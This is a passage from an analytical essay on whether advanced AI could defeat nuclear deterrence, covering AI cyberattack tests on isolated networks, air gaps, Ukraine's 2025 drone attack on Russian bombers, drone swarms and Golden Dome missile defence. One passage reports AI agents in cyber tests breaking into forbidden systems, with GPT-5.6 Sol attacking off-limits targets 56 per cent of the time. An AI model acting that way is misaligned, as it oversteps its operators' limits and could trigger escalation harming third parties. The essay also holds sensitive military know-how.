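Zero Energy resembles a military network in some ways that the earlier tests did not. It runs on the organisation's own machines, without cloud services, and AISI kept the internet switched off during the runs. The lack of cloud services makes the test more relevant to an isolated military system, though Help Net Security cites it as a reason the test is unlike most companies' networks.

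The tests still differ greatly from an attack on a nuclear command network. A router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. The models also attacked common commercial software, for which much technical material is public. Command networks mix modern computers with decades-old equipment, some of it analogue, whose documentation is secret. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that passed messages to its nuclear forces.

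The goal was also different. The models had to take control of one part of a network, and they could take as long as the run allowed. Blocking a launch order means disabling several different kinds of system at the same moment and keeping them disabled. An attacker who disables the last radio link a day late has failed, because the order could already have been sent over it.

A model that succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 could still have a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, it would defeat all five of a set of independent networks only 29 per cent of the time. An attacker would need 59 successes in a row to show a rate of at least 95 per cent. At $168 a run, that would be cheap in a simulation, but the result would apply only to the simulation.

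The tests are still not reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy and its successor never did. That leaves little reason to trust any limit that depends on a model's present skill. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A superintelligence would be far more capable than either Astra model, so protecting command networks has to depend on features that greater skill cannot easily overcome, such as separate hardware, human procedures and the attacker's lack of access.

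### Do air gaps settle the matter?

An air gap is the absence of any connection between a network and the outside world. Malicious software can still get across with the people and equipment needed to maintain what is behind it. Stuxnet entered Natanz, an Iranian plant with no internet connection, in this way and damaged about a thousand uranium centrifuges. It is the standard counterexample to the argument that no AI, however clever, could reach an air-gapped launch network from the internet.

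Nuclear command systems have the same weakness. They contain chips and software from commercial suppliers, and technicians install updates and replace parts. An insider may compromise them deliberately, under pressure or unknowingly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote in The New York Times in 2017 that an investigation had once found an unprotected electronic route into the naval network that broadcasts launch orders to submarines. The Navy then gave crews new instructions for checking that an order was genuine. Radio receivers are also exposed, because they are built to accept signals from far away.

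The United States is replacing much of its command network, which adds new openings for attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that this modernisation also makes it more pressing to decide how to integrate AI. Early-warning systems already use partly automated tools to detect and track launches. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, repeat their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. New digital equipment is easier to monitor and repair than old equipment, but it contains far more software and therefore more possible flaws. The safest arrangement is probably to have an old, simple radio link back up a modern one that has nothing in common with it.

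Advances in code-breaking could also matter. In December 2026 AI companies privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The National Security Agency told operators of sensitive military networks to move faster to stronger standards. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, three US bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government has not disclosed which encryption methods are affected.

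An attacker planning a disarming strike could use broken encryption mainly to read messages and perhaps to forge them. Reading a launch order would not stop it from arriving. A forged order to stand down would be more useful, but crews check orders against codes that officials printed in advance and delivered by hand, and breaking internet encryption would not reveal those codes.

Defenders also have access to AI. A government can use a model to test its own command network with complete documentation, real hardware and permission to break things, whereas an attacker must work from stolen fragments of information. This gives the defender a real advantage when both states have similar AI. The advantage shrinks if the attacker is years ahead, because the attacker's model could then find flaws that the defender's would miss. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government publication on using frontier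 models in cyber defence, cautions that tests on artificial networks give only a limited picture of how useful a model will be in practice. This applies to both defenders' and attackers' tests.

### Success that nobody can check

Stuxnet's developers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's, and a partial failure would only have meant damaging fewer machines. An attacker on a command network has no replica to practise on and cannot safely test the method on the real network. Switching off a rival's submarine radio for a minute would show that the method worked, but it would also alert the rival to a problem.

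The attacker could build a replica of the network, and a superintelligence might reconstruct much of it from stolen designs, purchase records and intercepted signals. But the replica would lack anything the attacker did not know about. Some backups, such as Perimeter's command rockets, are mainly for use in a nuclear war and emit almost no signals before then. A commander can also improvise, for example by sending a courier or borrowing a civilian transmitter.

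An attacker can also lose hidden access over time. Suppose the defender's updates and repairs have a 5 per cent chance each month of removing a piece of sabotage from any one system. The sabotage then has a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year in one system, and about a 5 per cent chance of lasting in all five if the attacker needs it in five separate systems. The attacker could replace what it lost if it knew about the loss, but software behind an air gap may be unable to report back. A defender who discovers the software may also leave it there, disconnected from anything important, to mislead the attacker.

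Even after an attack, it can be hard to tell whether it worked. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the United States had been trying to sabotage North Korea's missile tests by cyber and electronic means. Many of the missiles failed, but it was unclear how many failures were due to sabotage rather than bad engineering. A president deciding whether to order a disarming strike would need far better information before the attack.

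A partial success may only delay retaliation. Suppose each link takes *m* hours to repair on average, with repair equally likely at any moment. With *n* separate links, the chance that all of them stay down for *t* hours is

P = e^(−nt/m)

The table assumes an average repair time of six hours.

| Time the block must hold | One link | Five separate links |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 72% | 19% |
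| 6 hours | 37% | 0.7% |
| 24 hours | 2% | practically nil |

Blocking the order for half an hour could be enough to destroy silos before anyone could launch on warning. A delay that short is of little use against submarines, which could retaliate just as destructively a week later. Blocking the order can therefore supplement a physical attack, but the attacker would still have to find the weapons.

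A defender who expects such an attack can also delegate launch authority or automate part of its response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If a system were set to retaliate automatically when communications fail, an attacker who cut them off would trigger the retaliation.

### Spying that looks like an attack

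To prepare an attack on a command network, a state must first get inside it, as it would to spy on it. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has emphasised that the victim may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Code that copies messages today may be able to delete them after an update, and the victim cannot be sure that it has found all the intruder's code.

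Finding an intruder in the network is more alarming if the victim already feared an attack. Suppose a rival preparing a first strike would certainly be inside the network, and a rival with no such plan would be spying there one time in five. If leaders had put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, finding an intruder should raise it to about 5 per cent. If they had put it at 20 per cent because of a crisis, it should rise to about 56 per cent. Intelligence agencies most want to know about a rival's nuclear orders during a crisis, which is also when the rival has most reason to fear an intruder.

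The danger extends to wars that nobody intends to be nuclear. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), Acton examines systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also detect conventional ones and help missile defences intercept them. Some American communications satellites carry nuclear orders as well as ordinary military traffic. An opponent losing a conventional war would have good reason to attack these satellites, and Washington might then conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

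Acton describes several ways this could lead to nuclear use. The victim may misread a conventional attack as preparation for a nuclear one. It may fear that further losses would leave it unable to command its forces, and consider firing early or issuing threats. It may also worry that it is losing the warning data it needs to intercept incoming missiles, and decide to act while it still can. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its command or warning systems. Russia's 2024 doctrine contains a similar condition.

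AI agents could make such mistakes more frequent. OpenAI acknowledges that agents in one of its cyber tests broke into another organisation's systems. In later tests designed to elicit the same behaviour, run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. Astra's result suggests that training can reduce the problem. But an agent sent to spy on a conventional air-defence network could follow a shared link into a nuclear one without its operators intending it, and the victim would have no reason to believe them if they said it was an accident.

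Acton recommends that governments review the risk of escalation before approving such operations and consider agreeing to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. Compliance would be hard to check because a state cannot show that it is absent from a network. The agreement could still help, because a government that discovered an intruder would know that its rival had broken a promise, and an agency considering an intrusion would have to weigh the consequences of being caught breaking the agreement.

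## Small drones against nuclear forces: Ukraine's attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with drones that cost $600 to $1,000 each. The attack, Operation Spider's Web, is the closest real case to AI-assisted counterforce, although human pilots seem to have done most of the flying. Aschenbrenner expects a superintelligence to destroy an entire arsenal in a similar way, with millions of much smaller drones.

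### What Ukraine did

Ukraine spent 18 months preparing the attack. The Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* describes how its agents set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, bought five trucks and smuggled in 150 drones. Each drone carried 1.6 kg of explosive and a camera that let a distant pilot steer it. The agents hid the drones in wooden cabins, with batteries and solar panels to keep them charged in winter temperatures of minus 40 degrees. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the Russian truck drivers did not know what they were delivering. The agents had already left Russia when the drivers parked near the air bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off.

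The drones reached four bases: Dyagilevo and Ivanovo, 470 and 700 km from Ukraine; Olenya, about 1,900 km away in the Arctic; and Belaya, more than 4,000 km away in Siberia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by a defence intelligence company, adds a fifth target, Ukrainka in the Russian Far East, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way. If each truck carried 30 drones, the loss of one truckload would explain most of the gap between the 150 delivered and the 117 launched.

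Ukraine claimed much more damage than outsiders could find. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* says the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them. American officials quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Janes compared the attack videos with satellite images and counted 12 destroyed: seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium bombers and a transport aircraft. It found two more damaged and eight possibly damaged. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that Ukrainian government sources later said "at least 13" were destroyed, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how many others were damaged.

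Janes lists 12 aircraft as destroyed, all at Olenya and Belaya, two of the five bases Ukraine tried to attack. By that count, Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft destroyed.

The attack had little effect on Russia's nuclear forces. Only the seven Tu-95s count as strategic launchers, of which Russia has about 600, mostly missiles. The attack probably destroyed no nuclear warheads either. Russian bombers do not normally carry them, and Kristensen and colleagues think the warheads kept ready for bombers are at Ukrainka and at Engels, an air base in south-western Russia. The drones hit neither base.

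### Remote piloting and automatic guidance

Pilots in Ukraine flew the drones over Russia's own mobile phone networks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, explains that this hid the control signals among ordinary phone traffic. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that commanders assigned each pilot a target aircraft and provided a model of the terrain around it. The drones ran ArduPilot, free autopilot software that keeps a drone steady when the signal lags and can fly it along a preset route.

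The Security Service of Ukraine says that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and exploded when they reached their targets. An ordinary autopilot can also follow a planned route, so this does not show that any drone recognised a bomber by itself. CSIS reports that Ukrainian planners studied old bombers in a museum to find their weak points, and may have trained image-recognition software on them. But CSIS knows of no public confirmation that drones attacked autonomously, and CEPA found no direct evidence of AI guidance in the final approach. The Institute for the Study of War, cited in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

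As far as is documented, then, pilots flew the drones remotely with help from an autopilot. If AI contributed little, the number of skilled pilots limited the size of the attack, and software that could replace them would remove that limit.

### Russia's response

Under its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia could use nuclear weapons after an attack that disrupts its nuclear response. Ukraine's attack did not meet this condition, because Russia lost about 1 per cent of its launchers and could still retaliate. Another condition is a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that then cross the Russian border. The Spider's Web drones took off inside Russia, so on a literal reading they did not meet this condition either. Even when a condition is met, the doctrine does not commit Russia to using nuclear weapons.

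President Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond, according to a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, and it kept using its bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

Russia also moved dozens of its bombers to more remote bases within two weeks, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Relocates Strategic Bombers After Ukraine's 'Spider's Web' Drone Attack* (2025) reported from satellite images. Most of the Tu-95s went to Ukrainka. Building shelters took longer. The Moscow Times (2025) described new concrete shelters in July at Khalino and Saki, two bases near the front, but these early shelters were for smaller aircraft. By June 2026, at least 17 bomber-sized shelters were under construction at Engels, according to TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers* (2026). In October, OBOZ.UA's *Скільки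 стратегічних бомбардувальників тримає Росія на авіабазах "Енгельс" і "Оленья"* (2026) reported that only three frames were visible. Ukrainian long-range drones had put two more Tu-95s at Engels out of action in July and August, according to The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames*.

In early November 2026, Defense Express' *Moving All 10 Tu-160s, 37 Tu-95MS Bombers to russia's Ukrainka Air Base* counted 47 heavy bombers at Ukrainka, nearly four-fifths of Russia's total. Centrum.cz's *47 bombardérů na konci světa* cautions that the count comes from a satellite-monitoring group and that Russia has not explained the move. Ukrainka is about 5,400 km from Engels, beyond the reach of most Ukrainian drones. But the bombers have no shelters there, and Trench Art's *91% of Russia's Bear Bombers Are Parked Wing-to-Wing at 1 Base* describes many of the Tu-95s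 as parked almost wingtip to wingtip. Ukraine sent a truck towards this base in 2025. With so many bombers now there, a second truck that got through could do far more damage than the first would have.

### Why parked bombers are the easiest target

A parked bomber is large, visible to commercial satellites and full of fuel under a thin metal skin, so a small charge can start a fire that destroys it. Few airfields can take one. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, notes that only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have the 3,000-metre runway that heavy bombers need, and only four were suitable as permanent bases. Bombers in the air are safe from such an attack, but constant patrols would wear out aircraft and crews. Keeping bombers ready for immediate take-off requires early warning, which Starchak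 thinks Russia cannot reliably provide, and early warning against missiles would not have detected a truck outside the fence.

Russia had discussed building shelters since 2022. Starchak thinks it delayed mainly because its planners still assumed that fear of a nuclear response would deter any attack on part of a nuclear force. The United States also leaves bombers exposed. TWZ reports that drones recently swarmed over Barksdale, an air base in Louisiana, while its B-52 bombers were parked in the open.

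Drones also threaten other nuclear weapons at their bases. Starchak warns that similar attacks could reach submarines in port and missile systems whose positions are known. Kristensen and colleagues report damage from probable Ukrainian drone strikes at two bases for the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Satellite images from early 2025 show holes in the roofs of several missile shelters, but they do not show whether any launchers were inside.

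Spider's Web provides no evidence about weapons that have left their bases, or about weapons in silos, which none of its drones attacked. The pilots knew where to find the bombers, and trucks had brought the drones close to them. A drone that can fly for only a few minutes cannot search a forest for a mobile launcher, and underwater drones are limited by sonar and battery life.

### Could millions of tiny drones disable an arsenal?

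Aschenbrenner makes a larger claim in *Situational Awareness*, where he imagines "millions or billions of mouse-sized autonomous drones" slipping into a country to find and sabotage its nuclear forces. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a version in which miniature drones set off small explosions to block missile launch mechanisms. He thinks this is unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Neither writer gives calculations, but rough ones show the difficulties.

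Range and power are the most obvious limits. The Black Hornet, a reconnaissance drone that several armies use, weighs about 33 grams and flies for about 25 minutes, covering roughly 9 km. If it uses about 2.5 watts in flight, a solar panel half the size of a playing card would need nearly two hours of full sun to recharge it. On a summer day with the equivalent of four hours of full sun, it could cover about 20 km. At that rate, the journey from Ukraine to Belaya would take more than six months, and in a Siberian winter the drone would hardly move. A battery that stored five times as much energy would extend one flight to about 45 km, still far too short to cross Russia.

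Trucks would solve this problem, as they did for Ukraine. A million 33-gram drones weigh 33 tonnes, so a few trucks could carry them all. The attacker would then have to get the drones from the trucks to every target, and some silos and garrisons are far from any road where a truck could park unnoticed.

Payload is a more serious limit. A drone this size might carry 10 grams of explosive, so it would take 160 of them to match one Spider's Web drone. A silo's steel and concrete door can weigh about 100 tonnes and is built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. A million drones divided among Russia's 126 silos would bring about 8,000 drones and 80 kg of explosive to each. That might damage an antenna or temporarily jam a door, but 8,000 drones gathering around a silo would be easy to notice. Mobile launchers in their garrisons are much softer targets, so the method looks more promising against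 them.

Communications would also have to work differently. People could not pilot a million drones, so the drones would need to navigate and choose targets by themselves. The attacker could not safely rely on a phone network, because the defender could switch it off and many silos are outside good coverage. Clocks on the drones could start the attack at a fixed hour, but then the attacker could not call it off. The attacker would not know how many drones were in place unless they reported back, and their radio signals could reveal them.

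Each additional drone makes an attack harder to keep secret. Ukraine had only five trucks to hide, and few people knew the whole plan. RBC-Ukraine reports that most participants did not know the plan's purpose. The table shows the chance that nobody finds and recognises any of the hidden objects before the attack, if each has the same small, independent chance of being discovered.

| Hidden objects | Discovery chance 1 in 1,000 each | 1 in 100,000 each | 1 in 10 million each |
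|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trucks | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 150 drones | 86% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 drones | below 0.01% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 million drones | practically nil | below 0.01% | 90% |

Breakdowns alone could reveal the plan. If one drone in a thousand failed, a million drones would leave a thousand dead ones lying around nuclear bases. A guard who found one might take it for a toy or an ordinary spying device, but a dozen identical drones found at different bases would be much harder to explain.

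The attacker must also strike everywhere at once. Spider's Web was a month late because some of the truck drivers went on a drinking binge over the spring holidays, the head of Ukraine's security service told RBC-Ukraine. One of the five attacks then failed on the way. Ukraine could accept both setbacks because any destroyed bomber was a gain. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia stores nuclear weapons at about 40 permanent sites. If an attacker had an 80 per cent chance of getting its drones into position at each site, independently of the others, it would succeed at all 40 about once in 7,500 attempts. At 99 per cent per site, the chance of succeeding at all 40 rises to 67 per cent. Even then, missiles on alert could still fire, because these figures cover only stored weapons.

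A superintelligence would help most with planning, piloting and manufacturing, which took Ukraine's people so long. It would help less with fitting more energy or explosive into a 33-gram drone. Tiny drones may therefore be more dangerous as trackers than as bombs. The coalition in Iraq failed to find mobile launchers. A drone that attached itself to a launcher in its garrison and occasionally transmitted its position could solve that problem, and a larger weapon could then destroy the launcher. But crews could search their vehicles and listen for transmissions, and the attacker would need a working tracker on every launcher.

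### Two readings of Russia's restraint

Starchak concludes that attacks like Spider's Web, within a local conventional war, will not provoke a nuclear response. Russia had used these bombers for years to fire conventional missiles, first in Syria and then in Ukraine, so they had become ordinary military targets. He also argues that Russian nuclear doctrine focuses on the United States and on preventing a global war. Consistent with this view, Ukraine hit more bombers at Engels in 2026 and Russia again did not use nuclear weapons. On this evidence, a country can attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons without provoking a nuclear response.

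The opposing reading is that a limited attack by a non-nuclear state is weak evidence of what Russia would do if a great power tried to disarm it. Ukraine could not follow up with a nuclear strike, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear losing their missiles if they waited. If the United States had destroyed the same seven bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether it would attack their silos and submarines next. Starchak's own argument supports this distinction, because he says the doctrine is meant to deter a different attacker from Ukraine.

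Both readings can be right, since they concern attacks of very different sizes by different countries. Ukraine's attack suggests that a great power could destroy a few dual-use bombers during a conventional war without triggering nuclear retaliation, though even that is uncertain. It is not evidence that a country would hold back if an attack threatened most of its arsenal.

An attacker might try to exploit the gap between the two by destroying an arsenal a few launchers at a time. But as Russia's response shows, each attack gives the defender a chance to move and protect what is left. Starchak adds that Russia could make up for lost bombers by strengthening its missile and submarine forces, with no working inspections to reveal how far it had gone.

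He also asks how a state would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. Ukraine announced its operation the same day, but drones built to leave no trace could lead a nuclear state to retaliate against the wrong country.

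## Missile defence and whether an AI lead could outpace a deterrent

An attacker that expects to miss a few launchers can try to shoot down the missiles they fire. In the earlier example, a strike that destroyed each of 100 launchers with probability 0.99 had a 37 per cent chance of leaving none. Suppose each launcher has one missile, and a defence stops nine in ten of the missiles that survive. The chance that nothing gets through is then

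(1 − 0.01 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Even a defence that worked half the time would raise the chance from 37 to 61 per cent. A missile defence that would be hopeless against a full arsenal can therefore be very useful to a country that has already destroyed most of its rival's weapons. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) accepts that governments may value a limited defence because it makes a preventive or pre-emptive attack easier. It adds that a defence gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but affects rivals' plans immediately.

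The gain is much smaller if many missiles survive together. A shared fault that spared all 100 launchers would overwhelm a defence built for a handful of missiles. One missed submarine might also overwhelm it, since a newer Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles from the same patch of sea.

### Golden Dome's design, cost and schedule

Golden Dome is an American programme to defend the whole country against missiles. President Trump ordered it in January 2025, including interceptors in orbit that would ram missiles soon after launch. The US Air Force began studying this idea in 1961, and the Reagan administration's version, Brilliant Pebbles, was close to the current plan. Cheaper rockets have revived the idea. SpaceX's Starlink network now has more than 10,000 satellites, a number that seemed out of reach in the 1980s.

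Trump first said the system would cost $175 billion and be in service in under three years. The Pentagon now projects about $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon and CBO estimates cover different periods and possibly different equipment. The Pentagon has not published its full design, so the CBO had to assume one, which it called "one illustrative approach", according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

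The CBO's design for Golden Dome has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, tracking satellites, and several layers of interceptors on the ground (The War Zone, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). The orbital layer accounts for $743 billion of the $1.2 trillion total and could engage ten missiles at once. The CBO concludes that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they already have. Without the orbital layer, the 20-year cost falls to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told lawmakers in April that if the Pentagon could not build the orbital interceptors affordably, "we will not go into production".

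The orbital interceptors are still at an early stage. In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies, and it hopes to hold a first test in 2028. It has since dropped several companies from parts of the competition after poor results at the first checkpoint, according to UA.News' *SpaceX drops out of US Golden Dome software competition*. SpaceX lost its place in the software group but is still competing to build hardware. Anduril and Lockheed Martin also remain in the competition, according to Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest*. In August, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) reported that SpaceX and Northrop Grumman had finished important ground tests.

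China was the first to try intercepting a missile from orbit. In late October 2026, its Shiyan-33 satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people quoted in *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. One test falls far short of a working network, but it suggests that the United States would not be the only country with this technology. American officials worry that a weapon built to hit missiles could also hit American satellites.

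### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. During this boost phase the missile is bright, relatively slow and in one piece, so a single hit can stop all its warheads and decoys. To reach it in time, an interceptor has to be within a few hundred kilometres when the missile takes off. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth roughly every 90 minutes, so it is near a given launch site for only a few minutes at a time. In the CBO's design, keeping 20 interceptors within reach of a launch site, two for each of ten missiles, therefore takes 7,800 in orbit.

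Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate the size of such constellations with a model from 1990. A simplified version shows what drives the numbers. If the interceptor flies at speed *v*, the missile burns for *b* seconds, and the defence needs *s* seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor can reach targets within

R = v(b − s)

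At 4 km/s, with a 180-second burn and a 45-second delay, R is 540 km. If satellites are spread evenly over a share *z* of the Earth's surface, and E is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), the number in orbit for each one in reach is

N = z(2E/R)²

The table assumes a speed of 4 km/s, which Stein and colleagues consider the most feasible, and coverage up to 60 degrees north and south, which makes *z* about 0.87. The burn times come from their paper. The last row is a hypothetical missile, described by the physicist Richard Garwin in 1990, that would give up some payload to burn faster.

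| Missile | Burn time | In orbit per interceptor in reach, 45-second delay | Same, 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (North Korea, liquid fuel) | 289 s | 150 | 120 |
| SS-18 (Russia, liquid fuel) | about 250 s | 210 | 160 |
| Topol (Russia, solid fuel) | about 180 s | 480 | 320 |
| Fast-burning missile | 100 s | 2,900 | 1,200 |

The CBO's ratio of 390 interceptors in orbit for each one within reach of a missile falls between the two figures for Topol. Stopping a missile that burns out in 100 seconds would take a constellation about four to six times as large. Building a constellation would take years, but it needs no advanced AI.

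*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number higher, at more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuel missile. The figure predates the missile's first flight in 2023. *Cheap Method for Shielding a City from Rocket and Nuclear Warhead Impacts* (2008) summarises an American Physical Society study that found a reliable defence against solid-fuel missiles from Iran or North Korea would need at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, compared with 700 for liquid-fuel missiles. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) examined a constellation of about 2,000 positions against missiles that burn for three minutes.

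Much of the gap between 1,600 and the table's figures comes from the requirement to have an interceptor in reach "reliably". If the satellites were scattered at random, with an average of one interceptor in reach, there would be none in reach 37 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 5 per cent takes an average of three, or about 1,450 in orbit for a Topol with the 45-second delay. A planned constellation would have smaller gaps than a random one, but real interceptors also need time to accelerate, which the simple model ignores. So 1,600 is a reasonable estimate for one dependable shot at a solid-fuel missile, while the CBO's figures, which imply 780 for two shots, are somewhat optimistic.

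AI could shorten the delay. Stein and colleagues say a 15-second delay would require a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated system, and they warn that it would leave practically no time for a decision. Such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch. A country that had just begun a disarming strike would worry less about this, because it could treat every launch from enemy territory as retaliation. A 15-second delay would cut the constellation needed against Topol by a third.

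Faster interceptors would help more, since doubling the speed cuts the number needed to a quarter. But they need much more fuel. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that a 9.9 km/s interceptor would weigh nearly 20 tons. *Space-based Missile Defense* finds that slower ones would still be far heavier than the 40 to 80 kg that the contractor Booz Allen proposed for its satellites.

A hit during the boost phase may not destroy the warhead, which can keep flying and land short of its target, possibly in a third country. An attacker that protected its cities this way might be held responsible for a nuclear explosion in a city there.

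### Decoys in space

Once the engines stop, the missile releases its warheads, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This mid-course phase gives the defence much more time and lets it base interceptors on the ground near home. The United States already has 44 of them in Alaska and California. Their main weakness is decoys, because space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon shaped like a warhead travels alongside the real one.

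Suppose each interceptor hits its target half the time. Firing four at a single warhead gives a 94 per cent chance of stopping it. If nine convincing decoys accompany the warhead, the defence needs 40 interceptors, nearly the whole American stock, for the same chance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites the American Physical Society's judgement that, within 15 years, the current system will not reliably stop more than the simplest attacks, by a few unsophisticated missiles. Israel's success against short-range rockets is poor evidence that long-range missiles can be reliably stopped, because the rockets are slower and each threatens a much smaller area.

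AI is a promising way to tell warheads from decoys. If each warhead came with nine decoys and the defence fired four interceptors at every object it couldn't rule out, software that dismissed eight of the decoys would cut the interceptors needed per warhead from 40 to eight. But Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such software would need large amounts of reliable data on other countries' decoys, which those countries have strong reasons to hide. They could also stage misleading missile tests, so that software trained on the results would misidentify objects with high confidence in a real attack.

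### What one more missile costs each side

Strategists compare offence and defence with a cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of countering a weapon divided by the cost of the weapon. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. The ratio is ten, so the defence cannot keep up. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the costs of designing and building military hardware by an order of magnitude. If only the leading country had such AI, its interceptors would cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, and the ratio would fall to 0.1.

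This example assumes one interceptor per missile. A defence in orbit needs hundreds or thousands per missile, because most interceptors are too far away to intercept it at any given moment. The CBO puts the average cost of an interceptor satellite at $22 million. The American Sentinel, a new silo missile whose costs have risen sharply, provides a deliberately high price for the missile. The Pentagon's 2024 estimate was about $141 billion for roughly 650 missiles, or about $215 million each, including silos and command centres.

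| Interceptors in orbit per added missile | Cost now | Cost-exchange ratio now | Cost after a tenfold cut | Ratio after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 (CBO, two shots) | $17 billion | 80 | $1.7 billion | 8 |
| 1,600 (one dependable shot) | $35 billion | 164 | $3.5 billion | 16 |
| 2,000 (*Space-based Missile Defense*) | $44 billion | 205 | $4.4 billion | 20 |

A tenfold cut therefore does not reverse the ratio in any of the three cases. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, each interceptor would have to cost about $134,000 for the two sides to break even, a more than 160-fold cut. Russian and Chinese missiles probably cost less than Sentinel, which would make the break-even price even lower. Replacing satellites adds to the cost, because air drag brings them down from these orbits in about five years. The CBO estimates that keeping 7,800 in orbit for two decades would take about 30,000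 satellites.

The ratios apply to missiles launched together from one area. Missiles launched far apart come within range of different satellites, so one constellation could intercept several of them. But the rival would choose how to launch, and firing many missiles from one place is a standard way to overwhelm such a defence.

An attacker that strikes first needs interceptors only for the missiles that survive, so each missile a rival adds requires interceptors only in proportion to its chance of surviving. If 1 per cent survive, each added missile requires 16 more interceptors on average. These would cost $352 million today. A tenfold price cut would reduce that to $35 million, well below the price of a Sentinel. At the reduced price, the attacker spends less than the rival as long as fewer than about 6 per cent of the added missiles survive, leaving aside the cost of the weapons used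 in the strike.

Pimpale's conclusion is therefore more plausible for a first strike than for missile defence alone. But it depends on the attacker finding launchers and submarines, and a rival could respond by making its next missiles harder to find instead of building more of them. The 1 per cent is also an average, and the attacker has to buy enough interceptors for the case where one mistake lets a whole class of launcher survive.

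### Could AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

Pimpale bases his estimate on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, including finance and legal work, made up 21 to 22 per cent. He thinks AI could do most of the work in both categories. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent was the cost of producing and launching what they sold, which includes technicians' wages and materials as well as engineering.

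These figures do not support a tenfold cut by themselves. If AI reduced research and administration costs to zero, the companies would still have to pay for production. The total would fall to 31 per cent of its old level at one company and 51 per cent at the other, so costs would drop by a factor of about 3.2 or 2. In general, if AI eliminates a share *a* of costs, the largest possible reduction is

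1 / (1 − a)

A tenfold cut requires *a* to be at least 90 per cent. Even if research and administration were free, production costs would have to fall by about two-thirds at one company and four-fifths at the other.

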